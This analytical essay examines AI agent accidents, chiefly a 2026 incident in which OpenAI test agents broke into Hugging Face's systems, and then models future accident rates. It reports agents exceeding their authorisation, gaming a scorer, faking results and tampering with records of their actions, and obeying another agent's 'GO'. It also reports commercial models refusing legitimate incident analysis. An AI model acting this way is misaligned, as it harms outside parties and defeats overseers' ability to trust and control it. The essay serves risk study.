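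Agents worked out the expected answers within hours, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking up solutions, but agrees that many carried on because of their assumptions about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write its analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

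These conclusions about motive come largely from the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out what drove a decision. Here it is fairly strong evidence because it matches several days of actions and is often incriminating; one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they note.

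OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm went off, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed two days later.

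The alarm that finally led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. By then, Hugging Face had found the attack on its own and announced it. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

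The incident matches the worst rows of the table. The ban on internet access and the separation between agents both depended on one internal service that every agent could reach, so both barriers had the same weakness. The message board let agents build on one another's progress. A third barrier, software that monitors agents' reasoning, was not running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

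### Copies that make the same choice

Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Some refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". But a manager who asked 533 employees to break into another company would expect far more of them to refuse.

The 90% reflects more than what the agents had in common from training, because they had already spent hours on a board largely devoted to cheating and were reading one another's arguments for cheating. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board.

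Machines that share a design have failed together, as when one software release caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. But each car made its mistake separately, while the agents divided up the work, with one of them giving out hundreds of assignments. Some agents even risked or ended their own runs to collect information for the rest, whereas no driverless truck has ever wrecked itself to help another.

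Shared faults also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and a monitor misses one harmful action in ten. If these failures are independent, one harmful action gets through in 10,000 tasks. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent and so misses half of its harmful actions, one gets through in 2,000. A monitor from a different developer may share fewer of the agent's faults, and a fixed limit in ordinary software does not depend on any model's judgement.

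### Orders hidden in the material

An AI agent receives its owner's request and a stranger's web page in the same form, as text. If the page contains a sentence such as "forward the user's invoices to this address", the model may treat it as part of its task. The possible harm then depends on what the stranger wants, which no designer can list in advance. A false sensor reading can't give a machine new instructions in this way. When the Schiaparelli lander received a bad rotation reading, it could still do only what its programmers had written.

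A similar, well-documented problem occurred in the Hugging Face incident. One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noting in its reasoning that the task did not cover harm to real infrastructure. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that "authorization" had arrived and went ahead.

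In this case, an agent reached the right judgement, then abandoned it because of a message it had no reason to trust. The sender was another agent with a similar goal, not an outside attacker, so we can't use the case to estimate how often attackers succeed. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and is now training models to question unauthorised instructions. Training may not be enough and can have side effects, as OpenAI suspects happened with the email-copying scripts. A company can also limit the damage by not letting the agent that reads strangers' messages make payments.

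### Systems that react to the test

A learned model may come to behave differently during tests without anyone having decided that it should. Inspectors can usually assume that equipment such as a truck's brakes works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The best-known exception is Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company admitted in 2015 that software in the cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, but engineers had written that software on purpose.

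In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had faked results, so that the recorded command differed from the one the computer ran. All the fakes the researchers noticed were small trials, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless those logs are separate from the ones the researchers received. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before both came out.

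An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test is a serious problem for investigators and for anyone who calculates a failure rate from test results. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers would normally put the rate below one in 1,000. But if the agent recognises 90% of the trials as tests and behaves better in them, only the other 300 are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to one in 100. Testers who don't know how often the agent recognises a test can't calculate a limit.

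Awareness of a test may make an agent look worse than it is, rather than better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and they continued because of their reasoning about the scorer, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". Real customers' tasks usually have no scorer, so in this respect the test may have made the agents behave worse than they would in ordinary use.

### How much of this is new?

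Industry has some experience with intelligent opponents, because workers defeat interlocks. A machine operator who loses ten minutes each time a gate cuts the power may tape down the switch. Designers following ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, therefore consider why someone would want to defeat one. The same question is useful for agents. OpenAI had given its agents exercises that may have had no honest solution, and nearly all the exercises the agents discussed were ones no model had solved. It now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which reduces the motive to defeat a barrier rather than strengthening the barrier.

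Saboteurs look for gaps too, but they intend the damage, whereas these agents were after a score. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long worried about failures from a common cause, so they use different designs for the main system and its backup. Automated trading programs have set one another off before. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to each other's sales. Regulators responded with automatic pauses in trading. But those programs influenced each other only through prices and orders, and could not discuss a plan.

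Each feature of the Hugging Face incident has some precedent, but no machine in the accident record combined them all. Most of the people who have dealt with similar behaviour work outside industrial automation.

Computer security is the closest comparison, because it assumes that somebody is searching for a way in. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, a company blog post, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the incident a classic failure to isolate a system. He points out that engineers expect a modern web browser's sandbox to fail eventually, so they add further defences behind it. OpenAI's technical report similarly concludes that controls must be independent of one another and that nobody should assume any one of them is fully robust.

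Security experts may still have to change how they think about who might attack them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, the agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold something useful for the test. A company can thus become a victim without having an enemy or anything a thief would want. Agents may be easier to detect than human intruders. ETN's Finnish article *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Hugging Face's team first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and quickly realized that this was not an ordinary human attack.

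Fraud control is a better guide to planted instructions. Criminals have long sent accounts departments messages that seem to come from the boss and demand an urgent payment. A careful company calls the supplier on a known number before changing its bank details, however convincing the message is. The agent would have stayed paused if it had needed to confirm "GO" through a channel that other agents couldn't write to.

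Personnel management deals with people who have their own goals and may cheat if their targets are impossible. Managers usually set sensible targets, separate duties and run audits. But this relies on people being different, so that a colleague may object or report the problem, and on employees having a job and a reputation to lose. Unlike an employer, a developer can stop every copy of a model at once, as OpenAI did on 25 July when it stopped all use of the internal model.

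The main disagreement is over whether better barriers would be enough. Horatau's argument suggests that ordinary good practice would have prevented the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI judged the breach as much a failure of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) as of security.

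In the earlier calculation, training that cut the number of attempts from 100 to ten would reduce the chance of an escape from 9.5% to 1%. Barriers that each missed one attempt in 20 instead of one in ten would reduce it to 1.2%. But the barriers' miss rate is likely to rise as models get better at finding flaws, so a developer who improves only the barriers has to keep improving them.

### The safeguards were off

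A common reply is that these events are weak evidence about ordinary use. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* argues that they usually happen in tests designed to break the system, with the safety filters removed. It adds that consumer and business products require a person to confirm risky actions, restrict the agent's tools and can stop it.

OpenAI has some evidence for this. After the incident, it measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of a commercial product. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. The agents in the incident had been allowed to reason for far longer than customers' agents can, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely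 to join the message board.

The reply is probably right about frequency but less convincing about the barriers. OpenAI had switched off the filters, which seemed safe because the models were isolated, but the isolation failed.

The behaviour also began with ordinary work. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through an internal service to get to the internet. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Customers' tasks have missing files too, although customers' agents have safeguards that these training runs lacked.

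A 100-fold reduction is large, but how much it helps depends on how many tasks agents run. If, hypothetically, one unprotected run in 100 went out of bounds, one protected run in 10,000 would, and a service handling a million such tasks a day would still have 100 cases daily. OpenAI measured the reduction on attack exercises, so nobody knows whether it applies to ordinary tasks such as booking flights. The human confirmation that Tom's Guide mentions is also weaker than it sounds, since many users tire of permission prompts or switch them off.

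Later incidents at OpenAI suggest that test environments remained hard to secure. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports another escape in September, after which OpenAI suspended its most advanced training for 11 days. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That number is an allegation, and it doesn't show how many of the incidents involved customers.

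Some people will also routinely run capable agents without a developer's safeguards. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and anyone who downloads an open-source model can choose which protections to keep. People can have good reasons to remove some of them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with closed commercial models, the models' safety restrictions blocked the work, and the company had to switch to an open model that it could adapt and run itself.

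## Should accidents with AI agents be expected to become rarer, graver and more about interaction?

Almost nobody knows how many tasks AI agents carry out, so nobody can extrapolate an accident rate from the incidents so far. A simple formula at least makes clear what each forecast assumes:

yearly harm = tasks × failures per task × share not caught × average severity

A failure is a mistake or breach that would do harm if nothing stopped it. Guards, automatic checks and people catch some failures, and the rest become accidents. Severity is the harm that one accident does, measured here in dollars for simplicity.

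### Safer tasks, more failures

Suppose agents carry out 1 million tasks a year and fail in one of every 1,000, which makes 1,000 failures. Some years later they fail in only one of every 10,000, but people give them 100 million tasks a year, which makes 10,000 failures. The total has risen tenfold even though each task is a tenth as likely to fail. To keep the total at 1,000, the failure rate would have had to fall as fast as use grew, to one in 100,000 tasks.

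Whether accidents have become rarer therefore depends on whether we count them per task or in total. Someone deciding whether to use an agent cares about the rate per task, while a company that hosts other people's data cares about the total, because any agent in use might break into its systems.

The table keeps these task and failure numbers fixed and varies the other two factors. All the figures are invented.

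| | Failures a year | Not caught | Accidents a year | Accidents per million tasks | Average severity | Harm a year | Harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| Pattern holds | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 30 | $2,000 | $6 million | $0.06 |
| Pattern intensifies | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 50 | $20,000 | $100 million | $1.00 |
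| Pattern breaks down | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 100 | $200 | $2 million | $0.02 |

Yearly harm rises by a factor of 20 to 1,000 across the three cases because the number of tasks increases a hundredfold. Harm per task falls in two of them.

The formula has no term for the cause of an accident. An analyst has to count interaction failures separately to see whether interaction matters more, because their share of accidents can rise while their rate falls, as in aviation.

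A single event can also dominate the average severity, as the Air India crash did. In the second row, one accident costing $3 million would account for half the year's harm.

### The pattern holds

As models improve, they fail less often per task, but a larger share of their failures goes uncaught. They stop making obvious mistakes, such as a command that doesn't run, and the mistakes that remain look plausible. People who rarely see a mistake also check less carefully. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, and Anthropic's experiment, in which professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands, supports it.

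The checks themselves would cause part of the increase in severity. Suppose 900 of 1,000 failures would cost $100 each and the other 100 would cost $10,000 each. With no checks, the average accident costs $1,090. A check that catches 90% of the cheap failures and half of the expensive ones leaves 140 accidents, averaging about $3,600. The average accident is then more than three times as severe, although the agent is no worse and total harm has fallen by more than half.

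Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the study of agents' consistency, give a reason to expect the first part of the pattern, fewer accidents per task. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying, so market forces will usually push companies to control it, and regulation should fill the gaps. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person to become a rubber stamp or the company to lose business to a less careful rival. They prefer methods from other kinds of engineering:

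- circuit breakers, which stop the work when it crosses a preset limit
- least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires
- reversible actions, which let people undo a mistake

The first two reduce the share of failures that get through, and the third reduces their severity.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety pays comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the market, while Cruise and Uber had worse safety records and lost their programmes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused much of the difference, but they compare only four companies and admit that they don't yet know how much Tesla's more aggressive approach will cost it. Regulators could also take away a car company's licence, which no regulator can do to most companies that run agents.

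Their argument depends on companies paying for their own accidents, as they acknowledge. They list steamboats, meatpacking, mining and early aviation among the industries where companies passed the cost to others and safety suffered until regulators stepped in. A coding tool that deletes its customers' databases will lose customers. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the company that had to deal with the intrusion was an outsider, and the market protects outsiders much less than it protects customers.

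Narayanan and Kapoor also name three ways their optimism could prove wrong. Competition might be fiercer than usual, one company might be so large that its failure damages everyone, or an agent might escape from a small operator and copy itself. The incidents of 2026, which happened after they wrote the essay, make the third look less remote, though the agents in the Hugging Face attack did not set up copies of themselves outside OpenAI's control.

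Other researchers believe that a good organisation can catch nearly every error. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews with an average age a little over 20 land jets on a short, moving deck. They were replying to scholars who thought accidents in such systems were inevitable.

Rochlin and colleagues' best example is the equipment that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. Four engines control the cables, and separate teams set each one by hand for the aircraft's weight. Too heavy a setting can tear off the aircraft's hook, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll into the sea. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings over the radio and speak up if one sounds wrong. The carrier Enterprise had made about a million settings without a recorded error that lost an aircraft.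 They estimated the rate of serious uncorrected errors across the fleet at about one in a million, based on the memories of experienced staff.

That estimate is rough. A million settings without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below three in a million. Crews do not record the errors they correct, so nobody knows how much of the success came from careful setting and how much from listeners catching mistakes. The researchers also chose organisations that appeared to succeed, which leaves out any that had the same habits and failed. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later work in the same tradition, acknowledges that the original studies looked at parts of larger organisations that may not represent the whole.

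Reliability of this kind also needs constant upkeep. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw higher risks to the crew and equipment. APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety newsletter, describes how the submarine Greeneville lost its culture of reliability within hours. Its sonar operator and flight control technician did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required them to.

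For most agents, a dozen listeners like the carrier's would cost too much. Having a dozen people each spend one minute on every one of 100 million tasks would take about 11,000 full-time staff for a year. A bank could afford several independent checks on a $5 million transfer, but no one will pay for them on a restaurant booking.

One practice from aircraft carriers would be easier to copy. Any sailor on the flight deck, however junior, must stop operations on seeing a danger, and nobody is punished for being wrong. By contrast, when OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alarm to the agents' test in June 2026, they advised that the test did not need to stop.

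The pattern is most likely to hold where one company runs agents on narrow, mostly reversible work and keeps full records, as in software development or airline rebooking. The earliest sign in those records would be that routine errors became less common while reviewers missed more of the errors the company planted to test them. A rise in severity would take much longer to confirm, because severe accidents are rare.

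### The pattern intensifies

The agents in the third row of the table have fewer accidents per task than at the start, but each accident does twenty times as much harm. Three changes could produce this. People give agents more access, so one mistake can affect more systems. Agents act faster than anyone can stop them, as when one deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds. Agents also increasingly work with other agents, so a mistake can spread from one agent to another.

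The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory behind this case after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines a normal accident as one that needs two conditions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures in different parts combine in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part quickly spreads to the rest. When a system has both, a few small failures will sometimes bring it down even when "everyone tries very hard to play safe".

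Perrow doubted that more safety equipment would help. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, summarises his advice as reducing the potential for catastrophe instead of adding complexity. Williams describes an example of the trouble complexity can cause from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers introduced controllers that adjusted themselves to the plant they ran. Some worked steadily for a long time and then suddenly started swinging back and forth, because the data from the steady period had varied too little to keep their settings accurate. Engineers could reduce the swings with more complex controllers, but those brought new problems.

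Perrow's theory does not predict how often such accidents will happen. Williams cites Shrivastava and colleagues, who object that an inevitable accident hardly matters if it is expected only long after the system has been retired. With agents, heavy use makes rare accidents happen sooner. A combination of failures that arises once in 100 million tasks would occur about once a century at 1 million tasks a year, and about once a year at 100 million.

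In 1984 Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But he does not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, the kind his theory explains, because the managers had not tried hard to be safe. His correct forecast should therefore be treated with caution as evidence for the theory.

By Perrow's strict definition, the agent accidents so far were also preventable failures of management. PocketOS had stored its backups where the action that deleted its data could delete them too, and OpenAI had warnings in May, June and July before its agents broke into Hugging Face. These accidents show that agents can do damage quickly and together, but not that such damage is unavoidable.

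Tight coupling is also partly a choice. Perrow recommends building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the next. Air traffic controllers similarly keep aircraft five miles apart to leave room for mistakes. A company can loosen the coupling between its agents by giving each one its own limited account, delaying large payments for an hour or preventing agents from messaging one another. These measures make agents slower or less useful, so companies in a hurry will be tempted to skip them.

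The two schools may be describing the same organisation at different times. In the account by Shrivastava and colleagues, people at first follow the procedures closely. A good safety record makes them relax, and each team adapts the rules to save time. When an emergency requires everyone to act together again, they no longer know how. Experienced Claude Code users, who skip manual approval more often than beginners, may be going through the same process.

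David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches and resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years there, makes a more urgent version of the argument. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote in *The Atlantic*, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson says this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the scale of those failures grows with the models' abilities.

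In the formula, trial and error lowers the number of failures per task, but only after some failures have happened. That is reasonable when severity is low. Robinson told WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that the method worked well for chatbots, but that agents need far more rigour and redundancy because they act in the world. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he also cites a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

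Robinson wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants and airlines, with layers of safeguards, so that an ordinary human error "does not open a door to disaster". He blames the recent mistakes partly on how fast people at the laboratories work, according to the Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

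Robinson also asks for "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. Aviation never achieved that. The first generation of jets had about sixty times the fatal accident rate of the newest one, and Tom's Hardware notes that both industries Robinson holds up as models learned through disasters. Their records are better evidence for trial and error with thorough investigation than for getting it right the first time. Robinson answers that AI companies can borrow what others already know, which is sound for the safeguards around a model, such as access limits and independent alarms.

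The comparison with aviation is less convincing for the model itself. Robinson says in the interview that if an AI system were better at getting out of its container than people are at keeping it in, people would have to rely on its wanting to do the right thing. Aircraft don't have wants, so the comparison doesn't help with the danger that worries Robinson most, though he thinks that danger is probably still some way off.

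Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from the uncertainty in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that restrictions based on harms nobody has yet seen need a stronger justification, especially when a less restrictive option exists. One such option is investing in resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover. In the formula, Robinson wants fewer failures and more of them caught, while resilience lowers severity. Resilience works well for a deleted database with a separate backup but does little for stolen medical records, because nobody can make them private again.

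The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually that AI resembles earlier technologies, when the effects may be gradual only at first. The objection is fair because small losses today are weak evidence of how severe losses will be once agents control more. But it doesn't show that a sudden change is coming.

Accidents are most likely to become rarer, graver and more about interaction where agents have wide access and there is little time for checks, such as when they manage computer networks, move money, test cyberattacks or work in large groups. The earliest sign would probably be an increase in near misses that spread from one organisation to another, or that continue after somebody has ordered the agents to stop, even as accidents per task keep falling.

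### The pattern breaks down

Industrial machines were expensive, so a company had reason to fence them, train people to use them and investigate when they failed. Agents are cheap enough to use for jobs that nobody would bother to check, such as sorting holiday photographs. If people stop checking altogether, the accident rate stays the same even when failures fall tenfold. In the last row of the table there are still 100 accidents per million tasks and most of them are small, so accidents are neither rarer nor graver.

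Many of these users will also choose a smaller, cheaper model over the best one, so failures per task may not fall tenfold either.

People may also have too little time to learn from experience with AI agents. The Navy's knowledge of carriers is mostly unwritten, and long-serving petty officers take it from ship to ship. Crews change a procedure only after a unit has shown that the new one works better. When the Soviet Union was building a large carrier, Rochlin and colleagues estimated that its navy would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance. The leading AI companies each release a major model about every five months, so a user may have only just learned one model's weaknesses when the next model replaces it.

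That argument applies more to users than to developers. Developers can keep their tests and access limits when they change the model, but a small business that has learned to distrust a certain kind of answer has nothing similar to carry over.

Some failures don't fit the old categories. When agents attacked Hugging Face, no part had broken and no operator had pressed a wrong button. An agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instruction is both the target of an attack and the cause of the harm. An analyst could count either case as an interaction failure or not, and the trend in interaction failures would depend on that choice.

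Estimates of how many AI incidents are intentional differ widely. Williams reviewed the 92 incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2021 and found some malicious intent in eight, or 9%. MIT's more recent classification of incidents from the same database counts about half as intentional. Misuse may have become more common, but the database has grown and the two analyses classify incidents differently, so the figures can't show how much of the difference reflects a real change in misuse.

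Sceptics of Robinson's remedy think most practices from aviation and medicine would not transfer. Checklists help in those fields because people understand the work well enough to know what to list, which is seldom true of AI research. If a company copies expensive practices that don't fit, its staff may follow them without thinking about their purpose. They may then start breaking the rules, and when nothing bad happens, breaking them becomes normal, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

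Aircraft carriers are a partial counterexample to the sceptics' view. Nobody on or off the ship knew every task, the manuals seldom explained how the tasks fitted together, and the crews still became very reliable. But they did so by constantly repeating the same work, which supports the sceptics' view of work that keeps changing. The sceptics also worry about fields where people can't simulate failures. Developers can cheaply run thousands of simulations of ordinary agent tasks, but realistically simulating an agent that escapes control is difficult and may itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face test was.

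The breakdown is most likely among people who use agents at home, in small businesses, and in free tools with no operator behind them. The earliest sign would be complaints that increase as fast as use and describe the same mistakes after each new release. These would appear in refund requests and support messages before they appeared in any incident database.

### Three outcomes in one total

Agents are already used in ways that favour each of the three outcomes, so the most likely future contains all three. It is reasonable to expect accidents to become rarer and graver in supervised work inside companies, but not across agents as a whole.

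Suppose 90 million of the 100 million tasks are small jobs that nobody checks, 9 million are supervised company work and 1 million give the agent wide access. Each group has the accident rate and severity shown in its row of the earlier table.

| | Tasks | Accidents | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked cheap jobs | 90 million | 9,000 | $1.8 million |
| Supervised company work | 9 million | 270 | $0.54 million |
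| Wide access | 1 million | 50 | $1 million |
| Total | 100 million | 9,320 | $3.34 million |

Overall, accidents fall from 100 to 93 per million tasks, and their average cost falls from $1,000 to about $360. A regulator who saw only these figures would miss that accidents involving agents with wide access had become twenty times as severe, and that 0.5% of all accidents were causing 30% of the harm.
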